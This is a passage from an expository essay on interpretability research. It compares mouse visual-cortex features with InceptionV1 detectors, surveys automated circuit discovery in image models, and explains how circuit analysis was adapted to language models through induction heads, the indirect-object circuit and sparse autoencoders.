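Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found some form of the feature that neuroscientists had suggested as a candidate in mice. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes V1 neurons that respond to one kind of pattern in one part of their receptive field and a different kind in another part.

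On the first day of the experiment, awake mice saw 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any picture, then used the networks to generate new pictures for selected neurons. On the second day, they showed these pictures to the same mice and recorded the same neurons again.

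The predictive networks learned from the mouse recordings instead of ImageNet's labels, so they couldn't have carried over features from a trained image classifier, which was the concern with the V4 neurons.

A neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture, so even a perfect model can't predict every response. The researchers corrected for this by dividing

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

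where CC_abs is the correlation between the predicted and average recorded responses, and CC_max is the highest correlation that the noise allows. The median was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

For each selected neuron, the researchers synthesized the single most exciting picture, then 20 varied pictures that should excite it almost as much. They did this by minimizing

(1/n) Σ_i max(0.85 − r_i / r_best, 0) − λ · min_(i≠j) d(I_i, I_j)

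Here r_i is the predicted response to picture I_i, r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting picture, and *d* is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two pictures. The first term penalizes any picture whose predicted response is below 85% of r_best. The second term pushes the two most similar pictures apart, and λ sets how strongly. It serves the same purpose as the diversity term in feature visualization.

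In the mice, the varied pictures produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting picture, below the predicted 85%. The researchers also tested control pictures that were even closer, pixel by pixel, to the most exciting one. Randomly altered versions of the most exciting picture produced only 55% of the response to the varied pictures, and patches of real photographs produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerated some kinds of change better than others.

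For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained a texture that could shift across the 20 pictures, while the rest always contained the same pattern in the same place. Ding and colleagues called this "bipartite invariance".

To test the description, the researchers built new pictures from it, with random pieces of a texture in one part and the fixed pattern in the other. These pictures produced 86% of the response to the original varied ones, compared with only 31% when random pieces of texture filled the whole receptive field. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the neurons could have failed to respond to the new pictures. Both parts mattered. Blanking out the texture in the most exciting picture cut the response to 33%, and blanking out the fixed pattern cut it to 74%.

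### Fine and coarse detail

The link to high-low frequency detectors comes from a further analysis of 1,200 randomly selected neurons. In about 77% of them, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, and in about 5% the reverse was true.

This could help a mouse see where an object ends. To test this, the researchers took photographs of birds with marked outlines and replaced the bird and the background with stripes of various widths and angles. They then searched for the piece of a picture that each neuron was predicted to respond to most strongly. For 99.1% of the neurons, that piece contained a boundary. Simulated simple and complex cells, the two textbook types of V1 neuron, usually responded most strongly to stripes without a boundary.

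| Difference across the preferred boundary | Share of mouse neurons |
|---|---|
| Spatial frequency only | 39.2% |
| Angle only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |

The researchers ran these tests on the predictive networks, not on the mice. Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, said in Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026) that experiments in real mouse brains had confirmed the properties the model predicted. The experiments did confirm the two-part structure. They confirmed the frequency prediction less directly, because the pictures shown to the mice contained the difference in detail but nobody varied it separately.

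The effect was also small in photographs. When the researchers varied the detail in one part and left the other unchanged, the median correlation between spatial frequency and the predicted response was 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part. The signs are as expected, but frequency explains only a little of how these neurons respond to ordinary scenes.

### Whether the mouse confirms the prediction

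Ding and colleagues cite the 2021 article on high-low frequency detectors and write that the mouse property "closely parallels" them. The similarity is real, but the two kinds of neuron differ in several ways:

| | Detectors in InceptionV1 | Two-part neurons in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Defining property | Fine texture on one side, coarse or smooth on the other | A texture that can shift in one part, a fixed pattern in the other |
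| Coarse side | Responds to coarse textures in general | Prefers a particular pattern in a particular place |
| How common | 15 of 256 neurons in one layer | Difference in frequency in about 77% of the neurons tested |
| Tests with artificial patterns | On the network itself | On a model of the neurons |
| Inputs | Separate groups for fine and coarse texture | Unknown |

InceptionV1's detectors seem to combine two general texture signals, so they might tolerate shifts on both sides. If they do, they differ from the mouse neurons in the property that matters most, the one for which Ding and colleagues named those neurons. Researchers could check this by synthesizing 20 varied pictures for each of the fifteen detectors and seeing whether the coarse side stays fixed. They could also show mice the patterns that the OpenAI team drew for InceptionV1.

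In the 2025 preprint of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding and colleagues claimed in the abstract that similar patterns strongly activate units in artificial networks, which suggested "universal visual representations". The published abstract omits this sentence. In the discussion, they propose only that the property "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision.

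The mouse result still counts for more than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the circuits team had named this candidate in 2020, before the match. InceptionV1 has dozens of families of neurons, so a researcher who compared them all with mouse neurons would probably find a loose match somewhere. Camera blur is also an unlikely explanation for the mouse neurons, since laboratory mice presumably grow up without seeing photographs. It may have encouraged InceptionV1 to learn the detectors, because photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background.

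However, the discovery wasn't fully independent of the network research. In their 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, for discussing the essay's links to neuroscience. Knowing about the detectors may have encouraged the mouse researchers to analyze spatial frequency, but it can't explain the two-part structure, because the method for synthesizing the varied pictures didn't depend on any assumption about frequency. The underlying cue was also already known, since psychologists reported in 1986 that people use differences in spatial frequency to separate an object from its background.

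The study is good evidence that mice and artificial networks both use changes in fine detail to find boundaries, and weaker evidence that they have the same feature. Whether they have the same circuit remains untested. Ding and colleagues did examine some wiring in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's neurons with an electron-microscope reconstruction of their connections. They analysed 706 connected pairs, which included 19 sending neurons.

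Ding and colleagues measured how varied each neuron's 20 pictures were, on a scale where 0 matches an ideal simple cell and 1 an ideal complex cell. The receiving neurons scored an average of 0.16 higher than the sending neurons. In pairs that came close enough to connect but didn't, the difference was 0.14. The gap between these two differences is small and only just statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). It fits the idea that neurons build tolerance step by step, as InceptionV1 does when it combines simple edge filters into complex ones. But it doesn't show whether separate groups of neurons supply the fine and coarse parts, as they do in InceptionV1. Ding and colleagues expect that more complete reconstructions will let researchers test how several inputs together produce the two-part structure.

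### Better networks, worse models of the brain

Other evidence points away from universality. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, reviewed how well image networks predict neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area that primates use to recognize objects. The usual method predicts a biological neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer:

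r̂ = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + c

Researchers fit the weights and the constant *c* on some pictures and test the prediction on others. For years, networks that classified ImageNet more accurately also predicted monkey neurons' responses better. This held until networks reached about 70% accuracy, when the best ones explained roughly half of the variation in those responses. More accurate networks have since made worse predictions.

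Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on other recordings from monkeys. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that beats people on the team's version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, neither size nor design nor training data explained why some predicted the responses better than others.

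One possible reason is that the newer networks use different cues. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognize an object, and compared these with the parts that influenced each network. The best-matching network captured about half the variation in people's markings. More accurate networks matched people less well because they relied more on cues such as background textures and written labels.

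This is some evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. If better networks were approaching a shared model of reality, we would expect them to become more like brains as well as more like each other. Networks may instead be converging because they have similar designs and learn from similar pictures.

The monkey study doesn't contradict the mouse study, because the mouse neurons are in the first visual area of the cortex and the monkey neurons are in a late one. Edges, curves and changes in texture are useful for almost any visual task, so even very different systems benefit from detecting them. Later features depend more on the task, and a network that labels internet photographs can benefit from clues that a monkey would never need. Linsley and colleagues also point out that researchers can model the early visual cortex of mice well without first training a network to recognize objects.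 Ding and colleagues modeled it this way.

The studies also measure different things, so a network could keep its curve and high-low frequency detectors while its later layers became worse at predicting monkey neurons. InceptionV1 is about six years older than the networks where Linsley and colleagues place the reversal, so their finding doesn't mean that InceptionV1 was a poor model of primate vision. Neither study tested whether the most accurate recent networks still have these detectors.

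The reversal may also depend on how researchers train the networks. Linsley and colleagues trained some networks to classify ImageNet pictures by relying on the parts that people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of neurons in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex significantly better.

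## Finding circuits in image models automatically

Researchers who work by hand can't check hundreds of networks for the same circuits. Since 2022, several groups have written programs that pick out the relevant part of a network. These programs also address a weakness in the hand-drawn diagrams, which show only some of a neuron's inputs. Olah and colleagues, for example, showed only three inputs to the car detector in mixed4c. Chris Hamblin, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez asked in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* what justifies such a choice, and how much of the detector's behaviour the simplified circuit preserves.

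### Pruning a network down to one feature

Their method starts with a trained network, a target neuron and a set of pictures. It removes as many connections as it can while keeping the neuron's activations nearly the same. It doesn't retrain what remains, so the result is a part of the original network. The connections it removes are kernels, the small grids of weights between two neurons.

Testing every possible circuit is out of the question. There are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. The method therefore gives each kernel its own score:

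S = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

Here *a* is what the kernel contributes to the next neuron at one position, and ∂f/∂a is how much the target neuron's activation *f* changes when *a* changes slightly. A kernel scores highly only if it contributes something and the target depends on that contribution. The method adds up each kernel's scores over all the pictures and keeps the highest-scoring kernels.

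Hamblin and colleagues tried this on 60 random neurons in each of several networks, including AlexNet and Inception. They measured the correlation between each neuron's activations before and after pruning, over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. Pruning by this method's score, or by either of two similar scores, preserved the activations better than keeping the largest weights. This suggests that reading circuits from large weights, as the OpenAI team generally did, may miss important connections.

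Neurons differed greatly in how much they could be pruned. In an AlexNet trained to have sparse weights, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original activations when half their kernels were removed. With a fifth or less of the kernels left, the results varied more and more, though a few neurons did well with one kernel in a thousand. For one neuron in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough. Its feature visualization looks complicated, but the strongest path through the small circuit apparently just detects a magenta dot to the right of centre.

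The method can also test whether a polysemantic neuron really has separate meanings. One AlexNet neuron responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If it were detecting something they have in common, a single circuit should produce both responses. The researchers pruned the network once for the terriers and once for the cylinders. Each circuit kept the response it was pruned for at sizes where it had lost the other. When they split the same pictures into two random groups, the resulting circuits did not differ this way. This is better evidence than the feature visualizations of neuron 4e:55, because it doesn't rely on a person judging whether two pictures have something in common.

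The measure of success is lenient, however. The researchers used the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit that shrank every activation to a tenth, or even reversed the sign of them all, would get a perfect score. The original activations would be easy to recover, but the next layer would receive the wrong numbers. Someone also has to decide which neuron is worth explaining. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extends the approach to the network's output categories.

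### Tracing a concept from layer to layer

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start with pictures of a concept instead of a neuron. The user also chooses the layers to search and the number of neurons, *k*, to select in each. For every neuron *m* in one layer and *n* in the next, the program calculates

A(m → n) = average over pictures of |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖/∂a_m

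where ‖a_n‖ is the overall strength of neuron *n*'s output grid. The program first picks the *k* neurons in the earliest layer with the highest total scores. In each later layer, it picks the *k* neurons with the highest scores from those already chosen. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, choosing again each time, until the selection stops changing.

The program found all four neurons of the 2020 car circuit in InceptionV1 when given 100 pictures of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with *k* set to 5. It also found other neurons that respond to cars. This supports the hand-drawn circuit and shows that it was incomplete.

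For a stricter test, the researchers retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. The network had to name the pair, so the researchers knew which concepts it needed. Cutting the neurons that the program had chosen for one concept lowered accuracy much more than cutting the most active neurons did. Cutting randomly chosen neurons, or those with the largest weights, had almost no effect. When the researchers cut the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it still recognized the loafer but not the car, giving roughly equal probability to every label that included a loafer.

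The "largest weights" rule in this comparison is cruder than the OpenAI team's method, because the team started with a neuron it had already identified. The pasted pictures are also unusually simple. But the program was also of practical use on CLIP, a more ordinary network that misleading text can fool. Rajaram and colleagues used 50 pictures to find a circuit that reads text about traffic lights. Removing it by cutting 6% of the connections in one layer raised accuracy on traffic lights with misleading text from 3% to 87%.

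The researchers name the fixed number of neurons per layer as the main limitation, because a concept may need two neurons in one layer and twenty in the next. The formula also gives a negative score to neurons that inhibit the next layer, so the program skips them, even though inhibition is essential to the OpenAI team's explanations of curve detectors and dog heads.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

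In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use circuits to sort the terriers from the cylinders, which Hamblin and colleagues did before looking for circuits. They take the 100 pictures that most activate a neuron and calculate how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed for each picture, using attribution with the gradient in place of the weight.

Each picture now has a list of contributions. A standard clustering method, k-means, divides the lists into a chosen number of groups, usually two. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and the program assigns a new picture to the group whose average list is closest.

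An example shows why contributions work better than activations. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and mazes. It has a weight of 2 from a fur detector, 2 from a line detector and 0 from a sky detector.

| Picture | Activations (fur, lines, sky) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 3, 0, 5 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 3, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Maze outdoors | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 6, 0 |

The two dog pictures have identical contributions, but the activations for the outdoor dog picture are closer to those for the maze picture than to those for the other dog picture, because the outdoor dog and maze pictures both contain sky.

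In ResNet-50, the method split one neuron's pictures into lipsticks and boars. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures within each group were and how different the groups were. By this measure, the groups were clearer than those based on activations. But people did not judge the groups, and the circuits go back only one layer. K-means also returns two groups when set to find two, even if the neuron has only one meaning.

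A deeper problem is the assumption that each feature has its own circuit. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron seems to combine separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Hamblin and colleagues found something similar in an AlexNet neuron that detects circles, where the circuits for arcs at two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Sorting by circuits could split such neurons even though each detects a single feature.

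Other programs look for several concepts at once. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) extracts a separate circuit for each concept in a picture, and *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) links concepts across layers.

### Measuring a circuit's quality

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run by itself, reproduces the behaviour of the full network. If *m* measures that behaviour, for example by the score for the correct label, then one common definition is

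faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

where *C* is the circuit, *G* is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the label scores 12 in the full network, 2 in the empty one and 10 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%.

A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, the share of the network's neurons or connections it includes, because the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself. Stability is how closely two circuits match when researchers repeat the search with different examples. Researchers usually measure it by dividing the number of parts the circuits share by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 neurons each that share 80 score 80/120, or 0.67.

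A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a second route to the same answer. To check for this, researchers remove the circuit and apply the faithfulness formula to the rest of the network. They call the result completeness, and a low value is good.

All these scores depend on how researchers remove a neuron. They may set it to zero, to its typical value, or to its value on another picture. Setting it to zero is simplest, but it can give later layers combinations of inputs they don't normally receive.

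### Why transformers, and perhaps vision, are harder

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224×224 pixels has 196. An attention head then lets patches exchange information. It computes for patch *p*

Σ_q α_pq V x_q

where x_q is the list for patch *q*, *V* is a table of learned weights, and the shares α_pq are positive and add up to 1. A convolution uses the same weights on every picture, but the network calculates these shares afresh from the patches' contents. Each layer has several heads, followed by a small network, the MLP, that processes each patch separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

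*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives several reasons why methods from language models are hard to apply to vision transformers. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the late layers, so they knew little about the features in the rest. Language studies use short texts, whereas a picture has hundreds of patches. With 196 patches, each attention head has 38,416 pairs to consider. Features are also harder to name automatically, because existing programs choose from a fixed list of concepts and miss subtle ones. The researchers named about 6,600 features by hand. Some in the middle layers took a lot of effort, such as one for the narrow space between two objects.

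Vision researchers also have fewer ready-made tasks. In a standard language test, a model has to choose which of two names completes a sentence, and researchers can remove the clue by changing the names. Photographs have no words to change, so Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used pictures in which software had replaced the object with plausible background.

Most of these difficulties come from transformers and the available tools, so they don't show that processing images is harder to explain than processing text. Researchers studying InceptionV1, for example, don't have to track pairs of patches.

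### Circuits of learned features

The 2025 study deals with the number of patches by averaging. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, then averaged each learned feature's activation over all the patches. To estimate how much an earlier feature *u* affects the output *m* through a later feature *d*, they calculated

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′)

where u′ is the feature's median activation. They chose the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that most affected those, and so on back to the start. Because gradients in vision transformers are noisy, they also applied a correction, which increased faithfulness by up to 1.6 times.

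They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures. These are the results for a standard vision transformer, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Neurons chosen by the method | 61.4% | 94.2% | not measured |
| Features chosen by the method | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

Causality measures how much later features' activations fall, on average, when the researchers remove earlier features. Faithfulness was lower in two other models, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP, but in both it was far higher than for the random circuits. The completeness column is less informative because even random features score 78.1%.

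In one example, the model recognizes a Granny Smith apple using features for green in the early layers, round shapes from layer 6, and the apple itself from layer 9. In another, features for colour contrast feed a line detector, which feeds a curve detector, much as in InceptionV1. This is some evidence that very different networks build curves in similar steps, but it is only one circuit.

The circuits can also reveal where the model relies on misleading cues. For example, it partly relied on graffiti to recognize freight cars. The researchers removed one misleading feature for each of seven labels with this problem. The model became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue (from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

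### Circuits of connections

Żukowska and colleagues looked for the connections between heads and MLPs instead of for features. They adapted a method for language models from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. For each class, they used 128 pictures, each with a copy from which the object was missing. A component *v* then receives

Σ_u [i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃)]

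where r_u(x) is the output of component *u* for the original picture, r_u(x̃) is its output for the altered copy, and i_uv is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if not. The program tries setting one connection after another to 0. If the score for the correct label barely changes, the connection stays out.

In a standard vision transformer, each circuit classified pictures of its class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the model's connections. The best competing method needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Finding the circuits takes a lot of computing time, because the program has to test every connection at least once.

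When the researchers repeated the search with different pictures of the same class, the circuits had a stability of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that circuits of equal size shared between 75% and 89% of their connections. The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy in the model. This is plausible, and the search could amplify the effect. If two connections carry the same information, the program can drop whichever it tests first, but then has to keep the other.

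The researchers used circuits to defend CLIP against misleading text in pictures. They found the circuits that the text acts through and subtracted its typical effect from their components. Large text on a picture then fooled the model 2.8% of the time instead of 39.1%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Defending against text around the border reduced accuracy on normal pictures further, to 49.9%. Doing the same with random circuits of the same size did not protect the model, which is good evidence that the search had found connections that matter for the attack.

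### Guaranteeing stability

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make circuits more stable by repeating the search 1,000 times for each class. Each time, they start with the same 50 pictures, delete each with a probability of 60%, and run an existing search method on the 20 or so that remain. A neuron enters the final circuit only if they can be confident that more than 95% of such searches would select it.

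They prove that each neuron they certify as in or out would keep its status after up to *r* changes to the original pictures, where a change adds, removes or replaces one picture:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here τ is the required share of searches, *p* is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the value before rounding is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. A higher *p* would cover more changes but leave too few pictures for the search. In language tasks, where the researchers had 100 examples and deleted up to 99% of them, the guarantee covered up to 59 changes.

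The certified circuits for ResNet-101 had 34% of the neurons and recognized 95% of the pictures of their class, compared with 70% and 83% for ordinary circuits. For digital watches, the procedure kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped ones that respond to hands and wrists.

The researchers measured the 95% accuracy on the same pictures they had used to find the circuits. The full network recognized only 78% of those pictures, so the circuits don't reproduce its behaviour. On photographs selected to fool image classifiers, the circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes misleading features, but they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on this test.

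One of their results fits this suspicion. The circuits scored 98% and the full network 81% on another test set, which contains only objects that are not among the network's labels, so every label is wrong. If the score counts how often a circuit gives the label it was built for, a high score here is a fault. Testing each circuit on pictures of other classes would show whether the suspicion is right. The main accuracy figures of Żukowska and colleagues also measure only the target class, so they have the same gap.

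### Whether a small circuit is an understood algorithm

A program that finds a small, faithful circuit reduces the number of parts that someone has to explain. To understand the circuit in Olah and colleagues' sense, a person still has to explain its features and read its weights as an algorithm.

That number can still be large. By a rough count, the transformer that Żukowska and colleagues studied has about 2,000 connections between components, so a tenth of them is about 200. Each connection carries 768 numbers for every patch. Knowing that a connection matters also doesn't reveal what information passes through it.

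Circuits of learned features come closer to explaining the model, because people have named their parts. But averaging over the patches discards position, and the curve circuit in InceptionV1 depends on where the lines are. Without positions, a diagram of line detectors feeding into a curve detector would look much the same as one for a detector of corners or zigzags.

Hamblin and colleagues came closest to the 2020 standard. Their 13-kernel circuit is small enough to read in full. They also predicted that circuits would inhibit their circle detector's response to corners. They tested this falsifiable prediction about how the neuron works by drawing corners of many sizes and angles, and the activations were all negative. But most neurons don't reduce to circuits that small, and none of these groups rebuilt a circuit by hand from its description, as Olah did with the curve detectors.

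## How the method was changed for language models

By the end of 2021, Olah and a new group of colleagues at Anthropic were trying to do for language models what the circuits team had done for InceptionV1. A language model receives a text, the prompt, as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary, often about 50,000, by how likely that token is to come next, then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

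Almost all language models are transformers, the design that vision transformers apply to patches of a picture. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the group's first long paper on these models, that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for them.

### Why the old procedure didn't work

One reason is attention, which moves information between tokens as it does between the patches of a picture. A convolution's weights belong to fixed offsets, but an attention head has none. At token *i*, it outputs

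Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the list of numbers that represents an earlier token *j* (or token *i* itself), and A_ij is the share of attention that goes to it, which depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head contains two separate mechanisms. Its query and key weights, W_Q and W_K, determine which tokens it attends to, and they called this the QK circuit. Its value and output weights, W_V and W_O, determine what it moves once it attends, which is the OV circuit.

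The residual stream causes a different difficulty. Every later layer reads from this running total, so any layer can directly affect any later one, and a model with 50 layers has 1,225 pairs to consider. The connection between two layers is the product of the weights that write to the stream and the weights that read from it, much like the expanded weights in InceptionV1. The product is more trustworthy than in InceptionV1 because there is no ReLU inside the stream, only a rescaling step. But the stream has no neurons. Rotating the stream, and all the weights that write to it and read from it to match, would leave the model's behavior the same. The individual numbers in the stream therefore have no special status, and a researcher can't start with number 447 and ask what it detects.

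Feature visualization also fails, because it relies on making pixels slightly brighter or darker, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". The model does convert each token into a list of numbers that a gradient can adjust, but the result usually matches no real token. Researchers can use the gradient to guess which tokens to try, but they then have to test each one. They mostly interpret a feature by looking at real texts that activate it and at the tokens it makes more likely. The texts are dataset examples, so they have the same weakness that was seen with the clocks in the study of 3b:379.

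Superposition is probably also heavier in language models. Each layer's MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have written to the stream, so it carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. By comparison, the narrow layer in mixed3a's 5×5 branch reduces the number of channels by a factor of only 12. Elhage and colleagues had little success finding MLP neurons they could interpret individually.

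### Attention-only models and induction heads

Researchers began with models small enough to analyze completely, which had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, multiplying the weights along the path from an input token through a head to the output gives a table of how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but each can be interpreted directly.

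One-layer models mostly store "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token and the current one make a particular next token more likely. For instance, "keep … in" makes "mind" more likely, and "keep … at" makes "bay" more likely. Because a head determines where to attend separately from what to copy, a single head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights.

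Two-layer models can do something more powerful. Suppose the text so far is "Nora Bell waved. Nora". A previous-token head in layer 1 writes into each position which token came just before it. An induction head in layer 2 then compares the current token with those notes. In this example, with invented scores, a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0:

| Token | Note about the previous token | Score | Share of attention |
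|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | none | 0 | 1.7% |
| Bell | Nora | 4 | 93.2% |
| waved | Bell | 0 | 1.7% |
| . | waved | 0 | 1.7% |
| Nora (current) | . | 0 | 1.7% |

The shares come from the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For "Bell", this gives e⁴/(e⁴ + 4) ≈ 0.932. The induction head copies mostly from "Bell" and raises the logit for "Bell", so the model predicts "Nora Bell" again. The name doesn't need to have appeared in the training data, because the rule is the same for any two tokens.

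Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier copy. The weights were consistent with this behaviour, since a summary measure based on eigenvalues indicated that the heads' QK circuits matched identical tokens and their OV circuits copied them. The researchers acknowledged that the measure is imperfect, but the test on random text could easily have refuted the theory. The evidence is about as good as it is for the curve detectors, and the explanation likewise holds for every input.

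Large models have MLPs and many more layers, so nobody could read them this way. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's logit. They then asked whether such heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text.

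"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports a study that followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, and the researchers rated it as medium.

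Later work filled part of this gap. The 2025 paper *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on predicting artificial sequences of tokens. With all the induction heads removed, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. This is causal evidence in larger models, but the task was built around patterns in the sequence, so it doesn't show that induction heads explain most of what a model learns from ordinary prose.

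Researchers still study the weights too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the text's length.

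### The indirect-object circuit

MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so a method that works only without them can't explain much of a real model. One alternative was to start from a behaviour, treat each attention head as a single part, and find by experiment which heads mattered for that behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. It studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object.

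On more than 99% of such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. To find which heads produce this difference, Wang and colleagues used "path patching". They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what the same head produced for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the difference fell sharply, the head had been contributing information about which name to choose. They then looked for heads that influenced those heads, and worked backwards to the start of the model.

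They ended up with 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | Copy "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
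| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Do the name movers' work if someone removes them |

Wang and colleagues tested what the name mover heads do as well as whether they matter. They passed names through each head's OV weights, as if the head had attended to nothing else. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This supports the claim that name mover heads copy names in general.

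The backup heads show that any experiment that removes parts of a model can mislead. They did little while the name movers worked, so a researcher who ablated them would have concluded that they had no role. Ablating a name mover would have led the researcher to underestimate it, because the backups partly made up for the loss. Labels can mislead too, since the induction heads in this circuit mark a repeated name instead of predicting the next token.

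Wang and colleagues proposed that a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal, but their own circuit failed the hardest tests of these criteria. They also left the MLPs in place. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer destroyed the behaviour, so the 26 heads can't be the whole explanation. Those heads are 18% of the model's 144, though the researchers put the circuit at 1.1% of the model by counting every head separately at every position in the sentence. The circuit explains the model's behaviour on sentences built from 15 templates, whereas the weights of the curve circuit explain a neuron's response to any picture.

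The task has nevertheless become a standard test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to look for signs of failure inside GPT-2 small, partly because researchers can compare their findings with the known circuit.

### Learned features in commercial models

An attention head is too large to explain in detail because it does many unrelated things on different texts. Neurons are smaller but often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) therefore applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. The best-known result was Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which researchers strengthened a learned feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

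This showed that a method tried on small models could find recognizable features in a large one, and that changing a feature could change what the model writes. It did not show how much of the model such features capture. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the activations of one layer with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after about 10% of its training.

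A list of features doesn't show how the model computes one feature from others, as a circuit would. An MLP sits between the features of one layer and those of the next, and its neurons combine many features in ways that depend on the text. Some researchers still built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features, but these circuits had thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

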